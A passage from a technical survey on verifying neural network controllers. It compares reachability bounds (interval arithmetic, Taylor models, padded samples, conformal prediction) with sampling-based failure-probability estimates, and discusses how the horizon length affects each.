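*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same principle to a longer horizon. The networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing when another aircraft approaches. Failure means that the two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The state consists of the relative altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advice, and the time until the horizontal separation falls below 500 feet. That time starts at 40 seconds, and the networks give new advice every second.

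The aircraft's accelerations are random, each taking one of three possible values at every step. The pilot responds one step late and, after an instruction to climb or descend, has a 20% chance of accelerating in the wrong direction. This model is deliberately cautious. Worst-case reachability would have to allow the wrong acceleration at every step, so it would probably find a collision however well the networks performed.

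MOSAIC creates new boxes as it follows the system, while Katz and colleagues divide the entire state space into cells beforehand. A neural network verifier lists the advice the network can give for states in each cell. The next states from a cell usually overlap several cells, so the calculation assigns each outcome's whole probability to the overlapping cell with the highest bound. It also assumes that the network gives the worst advice on the cell's list.

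These two assumptions can make the bound useless unless the cells are small in the right places. In a simplified version, the other aircraft always descended at 90 feet per second. The program first used small cells only where the network's advice changes. It then also split cells whose possible next cells had bounds further apart than a threshold:

| Splitting rule | Cells | Time (seconds) | Bound on collision probability |
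|---|---|---|---|
| Where the advice changes | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Also where next bounds differ by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Also where next bounds differ by over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| Also where the choice of advice matters | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

On the full problem, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It proved that the collision probability is below 0.0473 when both aircraft start in level flight, and below 0.0605 for every starting state 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. The highest bound was for an encounter in which both aircraft descend rapidly, with the other aircraft about 660 feet below.

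Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations from each of several starting points. The simulated probabilities were close to the proved bounds but never exceeded them, which suggests the bounds are fairly tight. A collision probability of up to 6% would still be unacceptable in real operation, so the result is more useful for locating weaknesses than for approving the system. For example, an early version of the calculation exposed an error in how the researchers had generated the policy.

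The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the method took ten days for four continuous variables. Katz and colleagues say it will not scale well to policies that take images as input.

### A tube around the noise-free run

The methods above require each action to have a finite number of outcomes, which excludes Gaussian noise. For systems with continuous noise, *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) gives a formula that bounds the distance between a noisy run and the noise-free run from the same starting state. With probability at least 1 − p, this distance stays within a radius r throughout the period T.

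If noise-free runs do not move apart over time, the radius is

r = σ·√((2T/θ²)·((n/2)·ln(1/(1 − θ²)) + ln(1/p))),

where n is the number of state variables, σ is a limit on the strength of the noise, and θ is any number between 0 and 1. For four variables, σ = 0.01, T = 10 and θ² = 0.9, the radius is 0.16 when p is 10⁻³ and 0.20 when p is 10⁻⁶. A failure probability a thousand times lower therefore requires only about a quarter more space, because the formula contains the square root of a logarithm.

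A program can then use ordinary reachability to compute boxes for the noise-free system and extend each by r in every direction. If the extended boxes avoid the unsafe set, the failure probability is at most p from every starting state. As with MOSAIC, only the system's behaviour is random.

### The smallest box around sampled runs

The simplest estimated enclosure needs no bounds on the network at all. Devonport and Arcak (2019), in *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification*, simulate N runs from random starts and disturbances and take the smallest box that contains all the final states. They prove that if

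N ≥ (2n/η)·ln(2n/δ),

then with confidence 1 − δ, a new run ends outside the box with probability at most η. Here n is again the number of state variables.

The proof treats each of the box's 2n faces separately, using the outermost slice of the state space in that direction that has probability η/(2n). If at least one sample lands in the slice, the box reaches into it, so the part beyond that face has probability at most η/(2n). All N samples miss a given slice with probability (1 − η/(2n))ᴺ. The chance that they miss at least one of the 2n slices is at most 2n times this, which is at most δ when N satisfies the formula.

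This guarantee accounts for randomness in new runs, through the share η, and in the sample used to build the box, through δ. The disturbed running example shows why both are needed. A test of 1,000 runs from x(0) = 0.1 has about an 80% chance of producing no failure by step 3. If no run fails, the sampled box avoids the unsafe set even though failures are possible. The theorem still holds because, at 95% confidence, it allows up to 0.74% of runs to end outside the box.

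Counting failures in the same 1,000 runs gives a tighter bound of 0.3%, but the box applies to any unsafe set, including one that the tester chooses after seeing the results.

Devonport and Arcak used the method on a powered leg brace that helps its wearer stand up. Twelve uncertain body measurements and six motion variables give n = 18, and they chose η = 5% and δ = 0.1%, which requires 7,554 runs. For the position of the wearer's centre of mass at the end of the movement, the sampled box had less than a sixth of the area of the box from an earlier reachability method. A box around samples can never extend beyond the true range of final states and may leave some of them out. This may partly explain the smaller area, so the comparison does not show that the sampled box is better.

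### Padding the samples

To enclose every possible run, including the rare ones, an estimate must extend beyond the observed states. The algorithm ε-RandUP, which Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, analyse, does this in three steps:

1. Draw M inputs from the set of allowed inputs.
2. Simulate the system from each input.
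3. Take the convex hull of the resulting states, which is the smallest set without dents or holes that contains them all, and extend it by a distance ε in every direction.

How much padding is enough depends on how strongly the system can stretch small differences. The Lipschitz constant L is a limit on this: two inputs a distance d apart lead to states at most Ld apart. Suppose that every point on the edge of the reachable set comes from the edge of the input set. Cover the edge of the input set with D balls of radius ε/(2L), and suppose that a random input lands in any given ball with probability at least Λ. Then the padded hull contains the whole reachable set with probability at least

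1 − D·(1 − Λ)ᴹ.

If every ball contains a sample, each input on the edge shares a ball with a sample and is at most ε/L from it. The two resulting states are therefore at most ε apart, and the padding covers that gap. The probability that a particular ball contains no sample is at most (1 − Λ)ᴹ, so the probability that at least one of the D balls contains no sample is at most D(1 − Λ)ᴹ.

Only the tester's sample is random here. The reachable set is fixed, and the tester chooses the input distribution as a tool, not to describe real operation. A successful result therefore covers the worst case, and the confidence level is the chance that the sample was good enough.

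In the undisturbed running example, the next state is half the current one, so L = 0.5. With ε = 0.005 and starts drawn uniformly from [−0.1, 0.1], the formula requires 210 runs for 99% confidence. The padded interval then extends at most 0.005 beyond the true limits of ±0.05.

Now suppose the policy has a narrow defect that makes the next state rise to a sharp peak, with a height of about 1, within 0.00005 of the start x = 0.03. A test of 210 runs has a 90% chance of missing this region, and the padded interval would still end near 0.055. The theorem does not apply to that test, because the defect raises L to about 20,000. With this value, and with balls covering the whole interval because the peak lies inside it, the formula requires about 29 million runs. The guarantee thus depends on L just as a failure probability depends on the disturbance distribution.

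### What the Lipschitz constant requires

The Lipschitz constant L must hold for the whole loop over the entire horizon, so one must either derive it from the network's weights and the system's equation or estimate it. Lew and colleagues show how to find it by sampling for a ReLU network. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, so L is the largest slope in any region. If there are R regions and the smallest occupies a share v of the input set, M uniform samples reach all of them with probability at least 1 − R(1 − v)ᴹ. With 1,000 regions and v equal to one millionth, this bound requires about 11.5 million samples for 99% confidence.

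The condition on edges can also fail. If a policy sends each x between −0.1 and 0.1 to |x|, the lowest reachable state is zero, which comes from the middle of the starting interval. The tester must then sample the whole input set, which takes more runs.

Enclosing every possible run is also harder with many inputs, because some sample must come close to each extreme. If a ball spans a tenth of each input's range, a uniform draw lands in it with probability below 10⁻⁵ for five inputs and below 10⁻¹⁰ for ten. Disturbances count as inputs, so a 50-step run with one starting variable and one disturbance per step has 51 inputs. The number of runs needed for an enclosure therefore depends heavily on the number of inputs, unlike the number needed to bound a failure probability.

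### A test against a formal tool

Lew and colleagues compared ε-RandUP with ReachLP, a tool that computes sound over-approximations from linear bounds on the network. The system had two state variables, known linear dynamics and a ReLU policy with two layers of five neurons. The initial states filled a square with sides of 0.5. ε-RandUP used 1,000 samples and padding of 0.02, and the hull of a million simulated states served as the reference.

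Over five steps, both methods gave accurate sets. Over nine steps, ReachLP's sets were visibly too large, even with the initial square divided into 16 parts. ε-RandUP was more accurate and much faster. A version that enclosed the samples in a ball instead of a convex hull took about the same time but gave a larger set.

The statistical guarantee in this experiment is weaker than the accuracy suggests. Lew and colleagues calculate that about 1,400 starts on the edge of the square are enough for 99.99% confidence. They assume L = 1 because the policy stabilises the system. But runs of a stable system can move apart before they converge, so stability does not guarantee that L is at most 1. The same formula requires about 2,900 starts if L is 2 and 16,100 if it is 10.

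ε-RandUP also ran inside a conventional planner for a free-floating robot of uncertain mass. The planner ran ten times per second with 1,000 samples, and the robot reached its goal safely. With a planner that ignored the uncertainty, the robot collided with an obstacle.

### GoTube

GoTube, the algorithm that Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, present, builds a sequence of balls around one central run. It applies to systems that change continuously in time. At each chosen time, the program works as follows:

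1. Draw starts from the surface of the initial ball and simulate them.
2. Find m, the largest distance between any of these runs and the central run.
3. Set the radius of the new ball to μm, where μ is slightly more than 1.
4. Calculate how much of the initial surface the samples account for, and draw more if this does not give the required confidence.

The fourth step surrounds each sampled start with a cap, a region where every start also leads to a point inside the ball. If the sampled run ends at distance d from the centre and the distance between runs from nearby starts grows by at most a factor of λ, the cap has radius (μm − d)/λ. For example, the radius is 0.1 if m = 1, μ = 1.1, d = 0.8 and λ = 3. Starts that lead well inside the ball have large caps, so the program can cover most of the surface with few samples there. A larger μ also enlarges the caps, but it makes the final tube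 wider.

ε-RandUP uses one stretching limit for the whole input set, and the tester must supply it. GoTube uses local limits and estimates them from the samples. *TubeDAgger* (2025), which uses GoTube to enclose the states that an expert policy visits, describes these estimates as statistical bounds based on quantiles. The confidence level therefore also depends on whether the sampled stretching rates represent the rest of the surface. A narrow defect like the one in the running example can escape both the simulated distances and the estimated rates.

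As with ε-RandUP, the probability in this guarantee comes only from the sampling, not from the system's behaviour. The calculation also treats each time separately. If each of 50 balls is correct with 99% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all of them are correct is in general only 50%, so a claim about the whole tube requires much higher confidence at each time. Lew and colleagues note that the analysis covers only ball-shaped initial sets, uniform sampling and smooth, reversible systems.

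### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction requires no stretching limit. It turns a model's past errors into a bound on its next error. Suppose a model predicts where a system will be after one second, and a tester compares its predictions with n real runs that played no part in its training. To cover a new run with probability 1 − α, the tester sorts the n errors and takes the one at position

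k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 10%, this is the 90th smallest error.

The proof relies only on symmetry. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, although an inaccurate model will have a large bound. If later runs come from a different distribution, the symmetry no longer holds.

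Small values of α require many runs. With α = 1% and fewer than 99 runs, k exceeds n, so the method gives no finite bound. With α = 10⁻⁶, a finite bound requires at least 999,999 runs.

The probability 1 − α in this guarantee is an average over the random draws of both the calibration sample and the new run. With 1,000 calibration runs and α = 10%, a particular sample typically gives a bound that covers between 88% and 92% of new runs. The guarantee also averages over starting states, so the cases where the bound fails may be concentrated in a small region of them.

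*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies this kind of reasoning to a network that has learned which states are safe. In an earlier sampling method for correcting the network's errors, a few large errors could make the verified safe set very small. The newer procedures allow some violations in the sample, but give a weaker probabilistic guarantee as a result.

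### Scoring a whole run

A safety claim over T steps needs error bounds that hold at every step of the same run. One approach divides the allowed failure probability α equally among the steps. With 50 steps and α = 10%, the bound at each step may fail with probability at most 0.2%. With 1,000 runs, that bound is the second-largest error in the sample at that step, so a few unusual runs determine the size of every set.

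Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2024 that gives each run a single score:

s = the largest of w₁e₁, w₂e₂, …, w_T e_T,

where e_t is the prediction error at step t and w_t is a weight. The tester applies the conformal rule once, to the scores of the runs. If the resulting limit is q, then with probability at least 1 − α the error stays below q/w_t at every step. No correction for the number of steps is necessary, because each run counts once.

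Prediction errors usually grow over time, so with equal weights, the last steps would determine the limit for all the others. Smaller weights on later steps prevent this. The tester must choose the weights using separate runs, because using the calibration runs would break the symmetry that the proof requires.

### Reachability on a learned model

Interval reachability and MOSAIC both require a known equation f for the system. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) replaces f with a neural network that learns to predict the next state. Its method, ReCORS, predicts a run from any start by repeatedly feeding the network's last prediction and the policy's action back into the network. It then uses conformal bounds to surround the predicted state at each step with a set that should contain the real one. A start passes if none of these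 sets touches the unsafe set. For complicated unsafe sets, a verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN can do this check.

ReCORS also trains the policy to pass verification. During training, another network predicts the conformal bounds, so the program can adjust the policy to keep the reachable sets away from unsafe states. The training horizon starts short and grows step by step. After training, Ma and colleagues recalculate the bounds from 1,000 new runs and check the policy from 2,000 new starting states.

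If a share v of N starts passes, they state that the probability of a safe run is at least

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))·(1 − α)·(1 − δ).

The square root term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and accounts for the random choice of starts. With their settings of N = 2,000, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the formula gives at most 0.83 even if every start passes, so the guarantee still allows a failure probability of at least 17%.

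The theorem assumes that the conformal sets have 90% coverage from every start, but standard conformal prediction gives that coverage only on average over starts. Subtracting α from the share of safe starts, v, instead of multiplying by 1 − α, avoids this assumption. With 95% confidence in the share, the result is v − 0.03 − 0.10, or 0.87 if every start passes. This is at least as high as the published formula's result when v is above about 0.72, so the unsupported assumption matters mainly for policies that often fail the check. The 10% is still an average over calibration samples.

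Ma and colleagues tested ReCORS in seven settings, including lane following, drones and a simulated car with 72 state variables. ReCORS gave useful guarantees on the cartpole for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five other training methods did so beyond 20. Two of those methods matched its guarantees on some drone tasks, but only because their drones learned to stay almost still. In several settings, other methods earned higher rewards but had much weaker safety results.

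Scoring whole runs made little difference in most settings, and dividing α among the steps worked better for one of the drones. The trained systems had errors of similar size throughout a run, so the best weights were often nearly equal.

In ReCORS, the real system may behave randomly, and the bounds also depend on which calibration runs and starts were sampled. If only the failure probability is needed, direct sampling is much more efficient. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs failed, counting failures would give an upper bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence, compared with 17% from the ReCORS formula. The conformal sets are useful for other purposes, such as training the policy or checking a new unsafe set without further runs.

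## How horizon length affects both methods

A longer horizon makes both reachability and sampling harder. In interval reachability, excess width in a box can multiply from step to step, so a proof that works for five steps may fail at the sixth. Direct sampling needs the same number of runs for a given upper bound at any horizon, but each run takes longer and the failure probability rises as the horizon grows.

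### Box growth in the running example

In the undisturbed running example, every run halves its distance from zero at each step, so the true reachable set after T steps is an interval of radius 0.1 × 0.5ᵀ around zero. Plain interval arithmetic treats the state and the action as unrelated. From the box [−r, r], it computes an action in [−0.5r, 0.5r] and a next state in [−1.5r, 1.5r], so the computed radius after T steps is 0.1 × 1.5ᵀ.

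| Step | True radius | Computed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.0016 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 5.77 |

Failure means |x| > 1, so the calculation proves safety through step 5 but returns "unknown" from step 6 onwards, although the true reachable set keeps shrinking.

With a larger network, the growth factor can increase as the box widens, because bounds on the network usually loosen. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) gives an example in which the error interval for the network's output grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth.

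### How many steps splitting adds

Cutting the initial set into ten equal pieces gives each piece a radius of 0.01. At every step, plain interval arithmetic halves the centre of a piece and multiplies its radius by 1.5. The outermost piece, [0.08, 0.1], therefore has an upper limit of

0.09 × 0.5ᵀ + 0.01 × 1.5ᵀ,

which is 0.87 at step 11 and 1.30 at step 12. Ten times as much computation has extended the proof from five steps to 11.

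Splitting the initial interval into m equal pieces divides its radius by m, which delays failure of the proof by about log m / log 1.5 steps. Ten pieces add about 5.7 steps, and a hundred add about 11.4. For a system with one state variable and a policy with two neurons, a 50-step proof would take about 64 million pieces.

With n state variables, dividing each variable's interval into m parts produces mⁿ pieces. If every interval widens by a factor of 1.5 per step, each additional step multiplies the number of pieces needed by 1.5ⁿ, which is about 5 for four variables and 130 for 12. Dividing only the boxes that have grown too wide, as Harapanahalli and colleagues do, reduces the total, but it still grows exponentially.

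Splitting is much more effective when it lowers the growth factor as well as the initial width. In the running example, the single cut at zero makes CROWN-type bounds exact and also extends the proof to any horizon. But a large network has too many points where a neuron switches on or off to cut at all of them.

### When the boxes stop growing

A stable system is not enough to keep the boxes small. The computed bounds must contract too, meaning that each step has to map a box to a smaller one. In the running example this depends entirely on the method. If the program encloses the result in a box after each step, the radius changes by these factors:

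| Method | Factor per step | Radius after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain interval arithmetic | 1.5 | 5.77 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Zonotope | 0.75 | 0.0056 |
| Taylor model, degree 2 | 0.625 | 0.0009 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 (exact) | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

Disturbances raise the requirement. Suppose that each w(t) lies in [−0.1, 0.1], which adds 0.1 to the radius at every step. If the growth factor is g, the radius after T steps is

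0.1·gᵀ + 0.1·(gᵀ − 1)/(g − 1).

For g below 1, the radius approaches 0.1/(1 − g), which is 0.2 for the exact bounds and 0.4 for the zonotope. Both prove safety for every horizon, because a box that maps into itself is an invariant set. With g = 1, the radius grows by 0.1 per step, so safety is proved only through step 9. With g = 1.5, it is proved only through step 3.

Harapanahalli and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous-time systems whose policy acts continuously. The distance between any run and the limits of its box at time t is at most

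eᶜᵗ·d₀ + ((eᶜᵗ − 1)/c)·(ℓᵤ·E + ℓ_w·D).

Here d₀ is the initial distance, E is the largest error in the bounds on the network, and D is the largest distance between the actual disturbance and the limits of its range. The constants ℓᵤ and ℓ_w measure how strongly the action and the disturbance affect the box. The rate c belongs to the embedding system, the equations that describe how the limits of the box move. If c is negative, the effect of the initial width decays to zero and the other errors level off. If c is positive, all three grow exponentially.

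Calculating c exactly is hard, so they also give a simple upper estimate, which is the growth rate without feedback plus a term for how steeply the network's bounds can change. This term is never negative, even for a policy that pulls the system back to safety, so the estimate can't show that a policy's feedback makes the boxes contract. In the running example, the discrete version of this calculation gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the same factor as plain interval arithmetic.

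Systems with several variables have a further difficulty, which Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, illustrates with a digital filter:

xₙ = 1.8xₙ₋₁ − 0.9xₙ₋₂ + input

The filter is stable, and its output settles near 14 when the input varies slightly around a fixed value. But interval arithmetic adds the widths of both terms, so the minus sign has no effect on them:

widthₙ = 1.8·widthₙ₋₁ + 0.9·widthₙ₋₂ + width of the input

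The interval is 0.1 wide at step 1, 117 wide at step 10 and about 10³³ wide at step 100. It grows even though the true system multiplies differences between states by about 0.95 per step in the long run. This happens because the widths are governed by the matrix with all its minus signs removed, which multiplies them by 2.2 per step.

### Bounding several steps at once

One remedy for the filter is to multiply its matrices first and compute a box only every k steps. Revol notes that the boxes converge once k is large enough for the combined matrix to shrink widths as well as states. For this filter, the smallest such k is ten. Computing ten steps at once multiplies the width by about 0.78 in the long run, whereas computing them separately multiplies it by almost 3,000.

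*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls reachability "concrete" when it restarts from a set at each step and "symbolic" when it covers several steps in one calculation. Symbolic calculations are tighter because they keep the relations between variables from one step to the next. Plain interval arithmetic is no tighter when done symbolically, because it discards those relations at every operation. But symbolic calculations require solving a larger problem, with one copy of the policy and the system's equation for every step.

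Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, automate the choice between the two. Their program bounds the first step from the initial set, then the first two steps together, then the first three, and so on. When it predicts that a longer calculation would exceed the time budget, it covers the remaining steps in jumps of about the length it has reached. They tested it on a car whose policy has one layer of 100 neurons, and compared the total volume of the boxes with that of boxes around a million simulated states:

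| Method | Time (seconds) | Volume ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 10.3 | 37.7 |
| Mixture chosen by hand | 400 | 4.90 |
| Mixture chosen by the program | 117 | 3.89 |

The total width of the one-step boxes was less than twice that of the sampled ones, but a moderate excess in each variable multiplies into a large excess in volume. The better result took 11 times as long to compute. In the worst case, the optimisation method's running time grows exponentially with the number of steps in one calculation, so a long horizon still has to be split into several calculations.

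A compromise is to work step by step but pass on a set that holds more information than a box. The method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) passes on a linear Taylor model, which records how the current state depends on earlier uncertainty. Over ten steps with a randomly initialised network, this method was about 100 times faster than computing CROWN bounds on all the steps together, but its bounds were slightly looser.

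Interval reachability gave mixed results over longer horizons. For six drones with 72 state variables in total, position bounds after 100 short steps were on average only 1.37 times as wide as the range of 100,000 simulated runs. For a single quadrotor under a neural policy, a horizon five times longer than in the main tests made the bounds infinite in 42% of cases. In the finite cases, the median volume was 18.6 times that of the sampled boxes. Splitting the three angles that describe the drone's orientation reduced these figures to 24% and 6.2. Both volume ratios exclude the infinite cases, so they understate how much the bounds grew.

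Another approach is to verify a policy under which the closed loop is contracting. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) take a fixed plan from a planner far too large for reachability tools and train a network of at most 100 neurons to keep the robot close to that plan. They then bound the entire run in one calculation, which works for plans hundreds of steps long. The proof covers only the small network following that plan, so a new plan needs a new proof.

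### Why frequent control steps hurt

The number of steps can matter more than the number of seconds. When a program encloses a square in an upright box after rotating it by an angle θ, the width grows by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ|, as *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) explains. Suppose a system makes one full turn, after which every state is back where it began. The final width depends on how many times the program draws a new box:

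| Boxes per turn | Angle per step | Final width relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 16 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 72 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 366 |

As the steps become shorter, the factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535. The growth per step is smaller, but the total growth is larger because there are more steps. Over the same period of driving or flight, a policy that acts 100 times a second therefore gives a step-by-step tool ten times as many chances to add excess width as one that acts ten times a second. Each action also requires new bounds on the network, which introduce their own errors.

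The limit is not caused by inaccurate calculation. *Simultaneously Dissipative Operators And The Infinitesimal Moore Effect In Interval Spaces* describes systems whose boxes expand at every step size, however small, even when the program solves each step exactly. Damping doesn't necessarily prevent this. Consider a system that spirals towards zero:

dx₁/dt = −0.5x₁ + x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₁ − 0.5x₂

Each run's distance from zero shrinks like e^(−0.5t). But on the right-hand face of a square of radius r, x₁ equals r and x₂ can be as large as r, so the face moves outwards at −0.5r + r = 0.5r. After ten seconds, every run's distance from zero is less than 0.7% of what it was at the start, while the square is 148 times as wide. A circular set would shrink with the runs, so whether the bound contracts here depends on the shape of the set.

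### Failure probability over a longer run

Sampling has no such excess to accumulate, but a longer run has more opportunities to fail. Suppose that a policy which has survived so far has the same small chance q of failing at each step. The probability that it survives T steps is (1 − q)ᵀ, so

p(T) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ.

If a policy that has not yet failed has a constant probability q of failing at each step, its probability of failing within T steps is 1 − (1 − q)^T, which is close to qT when qT is small. For q = 10⁻⁴, this probability rises from 0.1% over 10 steps to 63% over 10,000.

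Failures also become easier to observe, which reduces the number of runs needed to estimate p(T). For a relative standard error of 10%, direct sampling takes 100·(1 − p)/p runs. Each run stops when it fails, so its average length is p/q steps. Multiplying the two gives a total of 100·(1 − p)/q simulated steps:

| Horizon | Failure probability | Runs | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10% | 100,000 | 1.0 million |
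| 100 | 1.0% | 9,950 | 0.99 million |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 951 | 0.90 million |
| 10,000 | 63% | 58 | 0.37 million |

Sampling takes about a million steps in total whether the horizon is ten steps or 1,000, because the estimate requires about 100 failures and the system fails once every 10,000 steps on average. Dividing those steps into many short runs or fewer long ones makes little difference.

If the acceptable failure probability stays fixed as the horizon grows, the policy's failure rate per step must fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. A limit of 0.1% allows a rate of about 10⁻⁴ per step over ten steps, but only about 10⁻⁶ over 1,000. A drone that acts 50 times a second takes 180,000 steps in an hour of flight, which lowers the allowed rate to about 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ per step.

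The test also takes more computation as the horizon grows. Showing with 95% confidence that p(T) is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, whatever the horizon. Those runs take 30,000 simulated steps for T = 10, three million for T = 1,000 and 540 million for the hour of flight. The number of steps grows only linearly with T, whereas the number of pieces in the reachability example grew exponentially.

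### Extrapolating from short tests

It is tempting to estimate q from short runs and use the formula to calculate p(T) for a long one. This works only if the hazard, the chance of failing at a given step after surviving all the earlier ones, stays the same. If h(t) is the hazard at step t, the general formula is

p(T) = 1 − (1 − h(1))·(1 − h(2))·…·(1 − h(T)).

In the disturbed running example, with W = [−0.6, 0.6], the hazard for a run that starts at zero is zero at steps 1 and 2. It rises to 0.019% at step 3, 0.061% at step 4 and 0.068% at step 5, then levels off at about 0.07%.

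A two-step test would therefore produce no failures, however many runs it included. Scaling up the result of a three-step test would give a failure probability of about 6% for 1,000 steps, but the true probability is about 50%. The scaled-up figure is too low because the initial set contains only states near zero, whereas later states can be close to the limit. From x = 1, the chance of failing at the next step is 8.3%.

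Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. A robot that passes the only obstacle on its route in the first few seconds may face almost no risk afterwards. In other systems the risk keeps rising, for example because a position estimate drifts. If the drift causes a crash at step 900, the failure count from a thousand 100-step tests will not include it.

Short-horizon results can be safely extrapolated if the probability of failing within k steps is at most a from every safe state that the loop can reach. The probability of failing within mk steps is then at most 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ. An ordinary short test does not establish this bound because it averages over the initial set. Without the bound, testing for the full horizon is the dependable choice.

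### Importance weights over long runs

Importance sampling can lose its advantage as runs get longer. With independent draws, the weight of a run is a product of T ratios, so the average squared weight, or second moment, is a product too. If it is 1 + c for a single step, it is

(1 + c)ᵀ

for the whole run. Suppose the original distribution contains a strong gust at 10% of steps and the proposal raises this to 18.7%, which gives c ≈ 0.05. The second moment is then about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

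If a run's weight is independent of whether the run fails, the estimate needs about as many runs as direct sampling multiplied by the second moment of the weights. A useful proposal has to offset this increase by making failures much more frequent and giving them similar weights.

Most long runs also have tiny importance weights. After 200 steps with the extra gusts, a typical run has a weight of about 0.001, so a few runs with huge weights must bring the average up to 1. A test that misses those runs gives an estimate that is much too low.

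Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, study the same problem in a related task, estimating a policy's total reward from runs of a different policy. Their ratios compare the probabilities of actions instead of disturbances. They prove that, under certain conditions on how the system's states mix over time, the weight of a run tends to zero and the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially as T increases.

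The theorem concerns two policies that differ throughout the run. A proposal for rare failures can instead change the disturbances only at the few steps that matter. With c = 0.05, changing ten steps gives a second moment of 1.6 whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. But the tester has to identify those steps or train a proposal that detects dangerous states.

Another option is to weight each state by how much more often it occurs at that step under one distribution than under the other, instead of multiplying the ratios along the whole run. Liu and colleagues prove that this can reduce the growth of the variance from exponential to T², provided that the state ratios are known and bounded. In practice the tester has to estimate these ratios, which can bias the result. State weights can also increase the variance for short runs. In one two-step example from Liu and colleagues, the variance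 was 0.23 with ordinary weights and 0.32 with exact state weights.

The method that Xu and colleagues tested on the left turn avoids the long product in a different way. It keeps an estimate v(s) of the failure probability from each state. After a step from s to s′, it moves v(s) towards

(P/Q)·(r + v(s′)),

where P/Q is the ratio for that one step and r is 1 if s′ is a failure and 0 otherwise. For a finite number of states and actions, they prove that the estimates converge to the true probabilities. In a small grid world with a failure probability of 0.4%, the method needed about 8,900 simulated steps, compared with 78,000 for direct sampling. The runs averaged only 16 steps with the learned proposal and four without it, so this experiment doesn't test the method over long horizons.

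### How small differences grow

Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the closed loop can stretch the difference between two states. Over T steps, the difference can grow by a factor of up to Lᵀ. With L = 1.1, this limit is 2.4 after nine steps and 117 after 50.

A longer horizon can increase the number of samples needed to enclose every possible run. In Lew and colleagues' comparison of ε-RandUP with ReachLP, raising the stretching factor for the whole run from 1 to 117 would increase the required number of starting points on the boundary of the initial square from about 1,400 to about 218,000, for the same padding and confidence. The number rises faster with more state variables because the samples must cover a higher-dimensional boundary. Nath and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed for simulation-based estimates of reachable sets grows quickly with the horizon.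 Simply counting failures among sampled runs doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't require bounds on the runs between samples.

Model errors accumulate in the same way. Suppose that the model's prediction for a single step is wrong by at most e. The error after the next step is at most L times the existing error plus a new e, so after T steps it is at most

e·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = e·(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1).

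If L is 1, the sum is simply eT. For a model that can be wrong by one millimetre per step, the possible error is:

| Stretching factor L | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| 1 | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.1 | 1.16 m | 138 m |

These are upper limits, and errors in different directions may partly cancel. But if L is above 1, a model that passes every one-step accuracy test can still be useless for predicting a long run.

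In reachability analysis, the usual remedy is to add the possible error to the disturbance set W. The boxes then account for the error, but they enlarge it by their own growth factor, which may be higher than L. With e = 0.001 in the running example, the true accumulated error never exceeds 0.002, but plain interval arithmetic allows for 0.013 after five steps.

Sampling requires an explicit margin. The tester can enlarge the unsafe set by the accumulated error at each step and count every run that enters the enlarged set. In the disturbed running example, this means counting |x| > 0.998 as a failure. Starting from x(0) = 0.1, the failure probability by step 3 rises from 0.0229% to 0.0255%. The higher figure is a valid upper bound for the real system if the one-step error is at most 0.001. When L is well above 1, the margin eventually covers the whole safe region, and the test no longer gives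 a useful bound.

A simulator can also have the wrong probabilities. If, from any state, its probability for any event at the next step differs from the real one by at most ε, the error in p(T) is at most εT, whatever the value of L. An ε of 10⁻⁶ can therefore change the failure probability over 1,000 steps by up to 0.1 percentage points. That is negligible if the policy fails in 10% of runs, but ten times the failure probability if it fails in 0.01%.

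## Experiments with both methods on the same controllers

Researchers have used both set-based methods and simulation to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system, policies for simulated cars and drones, and competition benchmarks. Simulation often found few or no failures in controllers that set-based methods proved unsafe or could not prove safe.

### Searching backwards from a collision

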